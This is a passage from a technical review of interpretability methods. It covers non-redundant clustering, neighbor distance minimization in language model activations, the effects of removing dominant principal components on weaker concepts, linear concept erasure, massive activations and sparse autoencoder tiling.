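On the rendered objects, the two sequential methods found colour fairly well but did much worse on material and shape, as expected if errors in one view make the next one worse. Clustering in orthogonal subspaces also removes more than necessary. With six colours, it removes five of the 16 dimensions, whereas ENRC used two for colour, two for shape and one for material.

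The low scores for Niu and colleagues' method show that a joint objective doesn't guarantee good clusterings. Miklautz and colleagues ran the method only once on each autoencoder because it was slow, and only on a subset of the digit pairs. They ran the k-means methods ten times each and kept the best result. Having only one run probably lowered the method's scores, because there are so many local optima.

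In another test on traffic signs, clustering in orthogonal subspaces scored about the same as Nr-Kmeans, with 0.73 against 0.72 for the type of sign and 0.63 against 0.65 for colour. But this is a poor test of whether a method can find different clusterings, because two of the four types were red and the other two blue, so the type determines the colour. If the types were equally common, a perfect clustering by type would score 0.71 on colour.

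ENRC achieves its perfect scores partly by moving the points. This is useful for sorting images, but studying an existing network requires leaving its activations unchanged, so the Nr-Kmeans column is more relevant there. It shows that a network trained only to rebuild images can keep colour, material and shape in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and that an unsupervised search can find those subspaces.

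### Choosing the number of views

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew how many views to expect. Leiber, Mautz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Parameter Selection for Non-Redundant Clustering*, choose the number with the minimum description length principle. The best model is the one that lets us write down the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits for the model itself:

L(model) + L(data given the model)

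For Nr-Kmeans, each view costs bits for its number of dimensions and clusters, for the positions of its means, and for labelling the points, at log₂ k bits per point. The points themselves then cost

(m/2) log₂(2πeσ²)

bits each, plus a constant for the precision of the data. Here m is the number of dimensions in the view and σ² is the average squared distance to the cluster mean, per dimension. Tighter clusters make the points cheaper but the labels dearer.

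Splitting one dimension into two clusters, for instance, adds 1 bit per point for the label and saves half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the variance σ² falls. The split therefore saves bits overall only if the variance falls more than fourfold. Cutting a bell curve at its mean reduces the variance by a factor of 2.75 and saves only 0.73 bits, so the curve stays whole. Cutting a flat distribution in half reduces the variance exactly fourfold, but storing the extra mean takes more bits, so it stays whole too. Two separate groups justify a split once their centres are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Unlike the squared-error rule that Cui and colleagues used for stopping, this criterion can indicate that no clusters are left.

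It also detects the redundancy in the three-point example. Two views, one with two clusters and one with three, need log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits of labels per point. One combined view with three clusters fits the points equally well and needs only 1.58 bits, so it scores better.

Trying every combination would take far too long, so AutoNR searches greedily. It starts with a single noise space and repeatedly splits or merges spaces, keeping a change only if the total length falls. On 10,000 small images that varied in letter, colour and marked corner, it recovered all three groupings perfectly in every run without being given their number. Wang and colleagues' method, which finds independent subspaces before clustering, scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.70. An extension of Nr-Kmeans by Mautz, Ye and colleagues (2020) scored 0.95, 0.60 and 0.58. This extension sets the number of clusters in each subspace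 with a statistical test for more than one peak, but the user still has to choose the number of subspaces.

The shortest description can differ from the one a person would choose. On photographs of red and green boxes and balls, AutoNR returned one view with four clusters, because separate views for colour and shape would have taken more bits. On the face photographs, it split identity between two views, and merging them would have raised the score for identity from 0.68 to over 0.85.

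AutoNR handles only perpendicular subspaces, and high-dimensional data is also a problem. According to a 2026 tutorial from the University of Vienna, linear transformations work best on data of moderate dimensionality, whereas language model activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In one of the tutorial's examples, a method that Nr-Kmeans generalises assigned 1,450 dimensions to the clustered space and 1,622 to the noise space. The means of k clusters differ along at most k − 1 directions, so unless there were over 700 clusters, most of those 1,450 dimensions did not help separate the cluster means.

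### Dividing up a language model's activations

Huang and Hahn's method for language models, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), resembles Nr-Kmeans without the clusters. It looks for the rotation that brings each activation closest to its nearest neighbour within every block of rotated coordinates, by minimising

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest neighbour of ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾)

where N is the number of activations and ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the nth rotated activation in block s.

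Suppose a plane contains three mutually exclusive concepts and a perpendicular axis contains two others. Each activation combines one concept from the plane with one from the axis. Projected onto the plane, the points lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If the blocks mix the two sets of concepts, the points spread over a whole plane and their neighbours are farther away.

Information theory also gives a reason to expect this to work. The distance to the nearest neighbour can be used to estimate entropy. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so reducing the entropy of the separate blocks reduces the dependence between them. This argument applies only approximately to NDM, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance while NDM uses the distance itself. Blocks with a large spread therefore count for more, so variance still has some influence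 on the result.

NDM sets the number of blocks by starting with many small ones and merging them as it trains. At regular intervals, it estimates the mutual information between every two blocks, divides it by their combined number of dimensions, and merges the pairs that score above a threshold. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. In the three-point example, the two axes share one bit of information, so they would end up in one block, as they would with description length. But with NDM, the researcher has to set the threshold. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of blocks from 9 to 15.

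Huang and Hahn first tried NDM on the toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, where the true division of the features into two groups was known. Each group had one active feature in 75% of the examples and none in the rest. NDM began with six blocks of two dimensions. After 60,000 steps, each block contained features from only one group, and merging then produced two blocks of six dimensions, one for each group. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, and with 400 in 64, the result was close to the true division but not perfect, because training sometimes got stuck.

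The structure depends on how often the groups are active together. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the groups were no longer fully perpendicular in the network, so no exact division existed.

### What the blocks contain

In GPT-2 Small, NDM divided the residual stream after the fifth layer into 11 blocks. To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took an activation and looked for others that pointed in a similar direction within that block. For one occurrence of the word "a", the neighbours in one block were other occurrences of "a". In another block they were words that followed "under", in a third they were words at about the 118th position, and in a fourth they were words from texts about licences. The same activation therefore belongs to several groupings, just as a photograph can be grouped by the person it shows or by their pose.

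To check whether the model uses these blocks, Huang and Hahn replaced them one at a time in five tests with known circuits. Four of the tests use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the fifth, the model should give a year later than one in the prompt. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is close to 1 if a single block accounts for the whole effect. They calculated it for raw effects, effects per dimension and effects per unit of variance, so that a partition could not score well just by having one huge block or by concentrating the variance in a few blocks.

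NDM averaged 0.71 across all three versions. The principal components had their best average, 0.38, when the smallest blocks received the components with the most variance, and scored 0.32 when the largest blocks did. NDM did best on information about the previous word, where replacing one block had an effect of 3.60 and replacing any other had an effect of at most 0.03. It did worst on the subject's name, where the raw effects scored 0.50, below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory.

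NDM's settings were chosen on the same five tests used to score it, which inflates its result. Average scores for the 24 combinations tried ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Even the worst combination beat the principal components, so NDM's advantage over them doesn't depend on the choice of settings. Blocks built from groups of similar SAE features came closer to NDM, scoring 0.56 with the best of 13 settings. On two of the five tests, their raw effects were more concentrated than NDM's.

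For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as a false statement about which Nobel Prize Max Planck won. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the false answer about 60% of the time, and always did when they replaced one block of 256 dimensions with its value from a prompt about an invented person. A different replacement of the same block, which should disrupt only copying from the prompt, had no such effect, so the block seems to carry stored knowledge.

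### How well variance locates information

In the GPT-2 test with years, replacing one block of 64 dimensions that held under 4% of the variance lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The two blocks with the most variance together held 40% of it, but replacing them lowered the probability by only 0.7 and 1.2 points.

The principal components show something similar for the position of the subject in the sentence. The top 32 components held 78% of the variance but produced only 4% of the summed effect. The 192 components with the least variance produced the largest effect, but their effect per dimension was almost the same as that of the top 32, so low variance is no better a guide than high variance. Deleting the top components would probably leave most of this information spread over the other 736 dimensions.

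A dominant direction can also share a block with information the model uses, so removing the whole block to get rid of the direction would remove that information too. In one block after the ninth layer, almost all activations point the same way and differ mainly in length, with very large values at the token that marks the end of a text. Yet this block had the largest effect in the test on the subject's position at the end of the sentence, 2.31 compared with 0.78 for the next largest.

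### Limits of neighbor distance minimization

The blocks depend on the text used to find them. In all six settings that Huang and Hahn compared, activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, gave lower scores than those from a more varied collection. The best average score was 0.61 with OpenWebText, compared with 0.71 with the varied collection.

The smallest blocks have 32 dimensions, which is probably too many for a concept with only a few values, such as sentiment. Some blocks had no clear interpretation, including two of the 11 after the fifth layer and four of the 13 after the tenth. Others changed their meaning with the input. One encoded whether a fairly rare word had appeared before, but encoded the word itself if it had not. Huang and Hahn suspect that NDM mixed two subspaces in that block. They expect longer training to help because it generally improved the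 scores.

The assumption that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular would remain even with more training. If a model stores two concepts in overlapping subspaces, no rotation can put each concept in its own block.

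## What a projection does to the weaker concept

NDM and Nr-Kmeans search for directions that belong together. Subtracting dominant directions skips that search and removes whatever has the most variance. A small model can show when the shortcut works. Each activation is the sum of a strong concept, a weak concept and noise:

x = a·s·u + b·t·w + noise

The concepts s and t each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. The directions u and w are unit vectors, a is larger than b, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The four groups at (±3, ±1) are the simplest case, with a = 3, b = 1, u and w perpendicular, s and t independent, and no noise. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives different results.

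### What changes when PC1 goes

In the simplest case, PC1 is u and PC2 is w. Mackey proves in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA* that removing one principal component leaves all the others and their variances unchanged. The components are perpendicular and uncorrelated, so subtracting the data's projection onto one doesn't change its projections onto the rest. A plot of PC2 against PC3 therefore looks the same before and after PC1 is removed. Removing PC1 also doesn't improve how well a linear probe trained on labels for t fits its training data, because the probe could already give u a weight of zero.

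Removing PC1 helps methods that add up all directions in one score, because PC1 can dominate that score. k-means is one such method, as the four groups showed. For those groups, asking for four clusters instead of two would also find t without removing PC1, but this fails if the strong concept varies continuously. Suppose it is spread evenly along u with the same variance of 9. Cutting it into four slices and ignoring t leaves a squared error of 9/16 + 1 ≈ 1.56 per point, while cutting it into two slices and splitting each by t leaves 9/4 = 2.25. k-means minimizes squared error, so it chooses the four slices and misses t.

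Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The points (3, 1) and (3, −1) differ in t but have a cosine of 0.8, while (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have the same t but a cosine of −0.8. Removing the dominant direction changes these cosines to −1 and 1, respectively. The dominant direction also affects SAE training. Delisle and Tan report SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

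Mackey's result requires the removed direction to be a principal component. If the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), removing PC1 leaves a variance of 0.38, but removing the first axis leaves 1. Removing overlapping directions one after another can also bring back variance along a direction already removed. In Mackey's example, the data lie in a plane and have variance 1 in every direction. Projecting out the diagonal (1, 1) and then the first axis leaves variance only along the second axis, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the diagonal, so some variance along the diagonal returns. Projecting out both directions at once, with the joint formula, avoids this.

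### Overlapping directions

Now let u and w have cosine c. Then w = c·u + √(1 − c²)·w′, where w′ is perpendicular to u. Projecting out u deletes the c·u part, so the weak concept's signal shrinks from b to b√(1 − c²). The noise in the other directions stays the same.

| Cosine of u and w | Weak signal left | Stretch needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
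| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |

Removing a dominant direction does little harm to a weaker concept that overlaps with it only by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one takes away about 0.01% of the other's signal. Removing 1,000 random directions would still leave 87% of it. The serious losses occur when a network represents the two concepts in similar directions.

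The last column of the table comes from a theorem in *Hidden, not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026). A linear map can delete u and leave w unchanged if the two are not parallel, but it must stretch some vectors by at least 1/√(1 − c²). Such a map is an oblique projection, which slides points along u onto a line or plane that isn't perpendicular to u. The stretching restores the weak signal's length but amplifies the noise along with it, so t is no easier to read.

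Removing u can reduce a nonlinear decoder's accuracy on t much more than a linear probe's. With c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a decoder that first estimates s and then subtracts its contribution can identify t about 98% of the time before removal. After removal, no decoder can do better than 81%. The best linear probe reaches only 82% even before removal, because it has to avoid u to keep s from interfering. Comparing linear probes before and after removal would therefore make the damage look negligible, even though removal destroyed information that a nonlinear network could have used.

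When two concepts' directions have a cosine of −1, projecting out one also deletes the other. Samanta and colleagues studied this case in small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with two features, A and B, placed in opposite directions. In 30 such networks, the output for B ranked inputs with B above inputs without it 85% of the time. Projecting out B's direction lowered this to 50%, which is chance, and raised the squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046.

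Networks can learn this arrangement in training. When the researchers let networks learn their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs, and in 48% when the two features were made least likely to occur together. That change also altered how often each feature occurred, so co-occurrence may not explain the whole increase. Removing a dominant direction is therefore riskiest for weak concepts that rarely appear alongside the dominant one.

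Overlap also tilts PC1 away from u towards w, by about 3° at c = 0.6. Removing PC1 then leaves values of ±0.60 where s and t are equal and ±0.93 where they differ. Some of the strong concept remains, but the sign still gives t, and k-means still splits the points correctly.

### Correlated concepts

Correlation does more damage than moderate overlap. Let u and w be perpendicular again, with no noise, but let s and t have a correlation r. PC1 then tilts from u towards w by an angle θ, where

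tan 2θ = 2abr ÷ (a² − b²)

and the remainder is the single number −a·sin θ·s + b·cos θ·t. With r = 0.8, the two concepts agree for 90% of the points. The formula gives tan 2θ = 4.8/8 = 0.6, so θ is about 15.5° and the remainder is −0.80s + 0.96t. It equals ±0.16 where s and t agree and ±1.76 where they differ.

The remainder therefore contains two large groups close to zero and two small groups far from it, each small group with 5% of the points. Splitting the remainder at zero would recover t perfectly and leave a squared error of 0.23 per point. Putting one small group in its own cluster and everything else in the other leaves only 0.17, so k-means with k = 2 does that instead, isolating half of the exceptions.

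Before removal, k-means split the points by s, which matched t for 90% of them. After removal, the clusters match t for only 55%. Members of the new grouping do share an unusual combination of values, and the grouping might be easy to describe, but it is not the weaker concept. When a = 3 and b = 1, the best split after removal is by t only at correlations below about 0.68.

Even a probe with labels has more difficulty reading t. The gap between t's two values has shrunk from 2 to 0.33 for most points, so with noise of standard deviation 0.16, the probe would misclassify about one in six of them. As the correlation approaches 1, θ approaches 18.4°, the critical tilt at which misplaced points gave the two concepts equal variance in the remainder.

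Removing u itself would leave t at ±1, but u is hard to find, and labels for s alone don't identify it. The usual approach relies on a theorem from *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations. Under any convex loss, no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess if and only if all the concept's classes have the same mean. Erasing a yes-or-no concept therefore requires removing the difference between its two class means. In the example, points with s = 1 have the mean (3, 0.8), because most of them also have t = 1. Projecting out that direction leaves ±0.19 and ±1.74, almost the same as removing PC1.

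The theorem does not cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. After this projection, the two classes of s have the same mean, but thresholding the remainder at zero still gives s correctly for 90% of the points. The means are equal because the large values of the other 10% balance the small values of the 90%. A probe trained with the usual loss would not detect s.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when two yes-or-no concepts are associated. Suppose an edit gives both classes of s the same mean, and s also makes no difference to the mean among points with the same t. Each class's mean then depends only on its mix of t values. Because s and t are associated, the two classes have different mixes, so their means can be equal only if t makes no difference to the mean either. Removing s from the population as a whole must therefore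 either wipe out the linear signal for t or leave s readable among points with the same t. In the example, points with t = 1 have a remainder of 0.19 if s = 1 and 1.74 if s = −1.

He and colleagues tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. Traces of the erased attribute remained within groups in all four models. The more strongly two attributes were associated, the further the results of a test on the whole population diverged from those of a test within groups. They also erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays, where it is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the erased data did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

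Their remedy removes only the difference that s makes among points with the same t. In the model, that difference is u, so t stays at ±1. The remedy needs labels for both concepts, which someone searching for an unknown weaker concept doesn't have.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a different projection, SPLICE, for cases such as removing gender from CVs without losing profession. SPLICE is an oblique projection that gives the classes of s the same mean while preserving the covariance between the activations and t. In the two-dimensional example, it leaves ±1.44 and ±13.0, which is the earlier result multiplied by about 7.5, so k-means would still isolate the exceptions. Holstege and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If two projections delete the same directions, linear probes retrained without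 regularisation make identical predictions after either one, even if the projections treat the remaining directions differently. The choice of projection matters if the probe has a penalty on large weights, or if a frozen network has to use the edited activations.

### Concepts of similar strength

The tilt formula also applies to independent concepts, because their correlation in a finite sample is rarely exactly zero. For 1,000 points, a chance correlation of 0.03 is typical. With b = 1, this correlation tilts PC1 by 0.6° if a = 3, about 9° if a = 1.1, and about 36° if a = 1.01.

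If a = b and the concepts are uncorrelated, every direction in the plane of u and w has the same variance, so PC1 is arbitrary. In a noise-free sample, even a slight correlation turns PC1 to about 45°. Removing PC1 then leaves a remainder proportional to t − s, which is zero for the half of the points where the concepts agree. The other half splits into two groups, one on either side of zero. k-means with k = 2 puts one of these groups in its own cluster and all other points in the second, so its clusters match each concept for 75% of the points.

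Repeating the analysis on another sample may reverse the chance correlation, making the remainder proportional to t + s. This instability is a warning sign that one can check for without labels. PC1 and PC2 together still span the right plane, so the concepts are lost only when both components are removed. A method that rotates the plane before clustering, such as Nr-Kmeans, can separate the concepts because the squared error falls to zero only when its axes line up with u and w.

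Components further down the list are more likely to have similar variances. In a language model, the first component may stand out clearly, but the tenth and eleventh may have almost the same variance. Removing the top ten would then remove one of these two directions and keep the other, even though their order is not stable.

### Many copies of the same signal

So far, one direction contained the whole of the strong concept. Suppose instead that 100 coordinates each contain the same signal X = ±1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single coordinate identifies X almost perfectly. Removing one leaves 99 others that do it just as well. But subtracting the average of all the coordinates from each of them deletes X completely and leaves only noise. (The subtraction also makes the leftover noise slightly correlated, which can be misleading in its own right.)

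In the same model, the copies together form one strong component along u = (1, 1, …, 1)/10, with a = 10. A single coordinate has a cosine of 0.1 with u, so removing it leaves √(1 − 0.01) = 99.5% of the signal. A direction can therefore be good for reading a concept even if removing it doesn't delete the concept. Removing PC1 works here because PC1 is the average direction. Removing a probe's direction, however, may barely affect the concept, and repeated searches for truth in language models run into this problem.

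An example with two coordinates shows why probes often find the wrong direction to remove. The first coordinate is X + n and the second is n, where n is interference with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers X exactly. Its direction is (1, −1), but the class means differ only along (1, 0). Projecting out (1, −1) leaves a multiple of X + 2n, whose sign still gives X 84% of the time, whereas projecting out (1, 0) leaves only n.

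The probe gives the second coordinate a weight of −1 even though that coordinate contains no information about X. If a weaker concept were stored there, removing the probe's direction would damage that concept while leaving much of X in place. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to unrelated features even in a set-up designed to favour learning only the target concept.

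One response is iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), which trains a classifier, removes its direction, and trains another on what remains until classifiers no longer succeed. Successive directions are perpendicular, so the process avoids the problem Mackey describes with overlapping directions. But each round removes another dimension, which may contain part of a weaker concept.

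*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this process with a single projection along the difference between the class means. The single projection was enough to stop a linear classifier from separating the classes, and changed the rest of the space less. This agrees with the theorem in *LEACE* and is a good reason to prefer the difference in means when labels for the strong concept exist.

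Neither approach is guaranteed to remove every trace of the concept. Suppose a concept is encoded as distance from the origin, with "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1 or −1 equally often. Both classes have a mean of zero, so there is no difference in means to remove, but a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart. Clustering can still find such a concept after any number of linear removals, as long as they leave its direction intact.

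### Weak concepts in noise

The remaining assumption is that we can estimate the directions accurately. With d dimensions and n data points, random noise produces some directions that have high variance in the sample by chance. A weak concept has to stand out from these. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the exact threshold for large data sets whose noise has variance 1 in every direction. A component's total variance must exceed 1 + √(d/n). In the model, the weak concept's total variance is 1 + b²/σ² in units of the noise, so the condition is

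b² ÷ σ² > √(d/n)

Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) proves the same threshold for real and non-Gaussian data, and for any ratio of dimensions to samples. A component's total variance must exceed 1.71 when there are twice as many samples as dimensions, and 2.41 when there are half as many.

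Above the threshold, the estimated direction still differs from the true one. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard formula for the squared cosine between them. Writing g for d/n and h for b²/σ², it is

(1 − g/h²) ÷ (1 + g/h)

Below the threshold, the cosine tends to zero, so the estimated direction contains no information about the concept. The table gives the values of both formulas for activations with 4,096 dimensions.

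| Data points | Smallest b that stands out | Cosine with the true direction if b = σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.42σ | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.80σ | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.45σ | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25σ | 1.00 |

The condition does not depend on a, the strength of the dominant concept. Removing u reduces the number of dimensions from 4,096 to 4,095, which barely changes the threshold. Even removing 1,000 directions that contain none of the weak concept would lower the smallest detectable b by only 7%. If a concept lies below the threshold, removing stronger concepts won't help PCA find it, but collecting more data might.

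Simulations support the idea that each component can be tested separately. Baik and Silverstein generated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, with two strong components whose true variances were 4 and 3. Noise should raise their sample variances to 4.67 and 3.75, and the simulation gave 4.59 and 3.78. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that several components can each be compared with one common threshold for a much wider range of noise, where the threshold depends on how the noise's variance is distributed over directions.

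That matters for language models, where the "noise" around one concept includes thousands of other concepts with unequal variances. Tokens from the same text are also not independent samples. The numbers in the table are therefore rough and probably optimistic.

A better clustering method can't always find clusters below the threshold. In *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016) prove that for two equally large Gaussian clusters, no method can detect the clusters below it. With many clusters, or a direction that involves only a few coordinates, detection is sometimes possible in principle where PCA fails, but they conjecture that it would take an impractical amount of computation.

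Labels make the weaker concept easier to detect. With b = σ, the strong concept already removed, and 1,000 labelled activations in 4,096 dimensions, multiplying each activation by its value of t and averaging gives a direction whose cosine with w is about 0.44. Projecting new activations onto this direction identifies t 67% of the time. PCA does not detect w in the same data. So a probe may detect a concept that no unsupervised search of the projected activations could find.

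Noise also makes the removal imperfect. PC1 estimated from a sample is not exactly u, so projecting it out of new activations leaves some of the strong concept behind. When a is much larger than σ, the cosine formula gives a leftover of about σ√(d/n), which does not depend on a. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 points, this is 0.64σ, not far below the smallest weak concept that would stand out. For this reason alone, a probe may still detect the strong concept after the projection.

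### Predictions

The model gives six predictions for experiments on language models:

1. If the two concepts are independent and their directions nearly perpendicular, removing the dominant direction will reveal the weaker concept to k-means, cosine similarity and SAEs. It will do little for PCA or for a fully trained linear probe.
2. If the directions have cosine c, removal will shrink the weaker concept's signal to √(1 − c²) of its size, and no linear correction will make the concept easier to read.
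3. If the concepts are strongly correlated, clusters in the remainder will pick out exceptions to the correlation instead of the weaker concept.
4. If the concepts have nearly equal variance, the remainder will mix them, and the mixture will change from sample to sample.
5. If many directions carry the strong concept, removing one probe's direction will leave it readable, while removing the difference in class means will hide it from linear probes.
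6. If the weaker concept is below the detection threshold, removing stronger directions will not reveal it to an unsupervised search, but more data or labels may.

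## Removing the top principal components

Researchers were removing top principal components from word vectors before large language models existed. A word vector represents a word with the same list of numbers in every context. These experiments test the first prediction fairly directly, because frequent and rare words can have similar meanings.

### Word vectors

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) noticed that word vectors share a large common mean and that a few directions hold much of the remaining variance. Their method subtracts the mean and then projects out the top principal components, about one for every hundred dimensions, so they removed two or three from the usual 300-dimensional vectors. They call this counter-intuitive because people normally simplify data by removing the weakest components.

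The top two components largely tracked how common a word is. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), the argument for removing them is that word frequency arguably has nothing to do with meaning.

Mu and Viswanath used k-means to sort words into categories such as animals. With word2vec vectors, removing the top three components raised the share of correctly grouped words from 72% to 82% on one data set, from 75% to 84% on another, and from 54% to 58% on a third. With GloVe vectors, the share rose by one point on one data set and stayed the same on the other two. The method also subtracts the mean, but that doesn't change the distances between points, so the gains must come from removing the components. The two largest gains amount to only eight and four words, because those data sets are small.

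Cosine similarity also came closer to human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, by at most 5.6 points. Neural networks trained to classify text improved less consistently. A convolutional network's accuracy never changed by more than 1.4 points, which makes sense because a trained network can learn to ignore a direction.

### Coordinates that control cosine similarity

A transformer gives a word a different vector in every context. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied these vectors in four early transformers with 768 dimensions each. The cosine of two vectors is a sum over coordinates,

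cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ ÷ (‖x‖‖y‖)

so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributes. In two late layers of a model called XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99% or more of the average cosine between random words. When they dropped one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones.

"All Bark and No Bite" calls the few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity between activations rogue dimensions. Their values depend heavily on whether a token comes first in the text or is a full stop. Setting them to zero in the final layer of XLNet or GPT-2 hardly changed the model's predictions. The mismatch between their effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

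Timkey and van Schijndel then tested ways of correcting the cosines against human ratings of word similarity. Removing seven components with All-but-the-Top helped in most layers but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only PC1 worked better than removing all seven, so the other six probably contained useful information. In GPT-2's final layer, removing components gave no significant improvement, regardless of how many were removed.

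Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, was more reliable. It improved the match with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Like Davidson and Qi's reshaping, it shrinks strong directions without deleting them. Because it rescales each coordinate separately, it suits rogue dimensions but would have less effect on a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

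### Massive activations

In larger models, much of the top components' dominance comes from a few very large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined the roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer. At most four were massive. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. The massive values always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Neither coordinate is among the model's ten "outlier features", which are coordinates with fairly large values for many tokens.

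Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where the massive values come from. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. The early blocks are mostly feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately by multiplying linear readings of its activation. For an affected coordinate k, the output is approximately

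outputₖ ≈ λₖ(s·h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a unit direction and λₖ is a large constant. Only a few tokens have an h close to s, so only they receive massive values. The direction s is nearly the same for every affected coordinate, so the massive values grow together in fixed proportions. They therefore lie along one direction of activation space, which becomes PC1.

A few tokens can make a direction dominant. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 along some direction, the others have zero, and all other directions together have a variance of 500. That direction has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 95% of the total, though it separates only 1% of the tokens from the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one direction must dominate when the first token's activation is much longer than the others.

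Attention is the mechanism by which each token gathers information from earlier ones. The attention weights add up to one, and once massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that have them, which are known as attention sinks. Each layer first normalises its input by dividing each token's vector by the vector's length. After this step, a token with massive values gives the layer almost the same input whatever the text is about, so it works like a constant built into the model.

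Models rely on this constant. Setting the four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values left it at 69%. The model therefore needs these values, even though they vary little from text to text and so can contain very little information about the text. (Timkey and van Schijndel may have seen little effect in the final layer because the tokens had already had their effect in earlier layers.) This dependence is avoidable, since changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making it worse at predicting text.

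### Why sparse autoencoders disagree about PC1

Delisle and Tan studied how massive activations affect SAEs in the middle layers of ten models. They trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with a feature from another run was at least 0.7.

They also ranked the features by importance. They replaced the model's activation with the version rebuilt by the SAE, set one feature's coefficient to zero, and measured how much the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) increased. The most important features recurred less reliably than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

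The cause is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and suppose that the SAE has to produce a·v. One feature pointing along v would do. So would two features,

d₁ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u and d₂ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. If both have the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is a·v. These SAEs limit only the number of nonzero coefficients, so when there are coefficients to spare, nothing favours one choice of u over another. Each run covers PC1 with its own set of partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. The models had between 38 and 106 tiles each, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run.

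The same construction explains why tiles seem so important. Take a = 10 and θ = 60°, so that both coefficients are 10. Setting the second to zero leaves 5v + 8.66u instead of 10v. The squared error is 25 along PC1 and 75 outside it, so most of the error comes from a spurious vector that the second tile used to cancel. In four models, removing only the part of each top-50 feature outside PC1 caused 88 to 100% as much extra loss as removing the whole feature. A tile's importance score therefore mostly reflects how the SAE happened to divide up PC1, and is weak evidence of what the model uses.

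Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by penalising the sum of the coefficients. The sum is a for one aligned feature and a/cos θ for the pair, which is twice as much in the example. In GPT-2, the penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. However, it didn't replace the tiles with a single aligned feature. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty made the runs use the same partly aligned features, which the two-feature example doesn't explain.

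### Error that the usual score hides

Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let FVU be the fraction of variance unexplained. Squared errors add up over perpendicular directions, so

FVU = w·FVU(PC1) + (1 − w)·FVU(rest)

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible and gives

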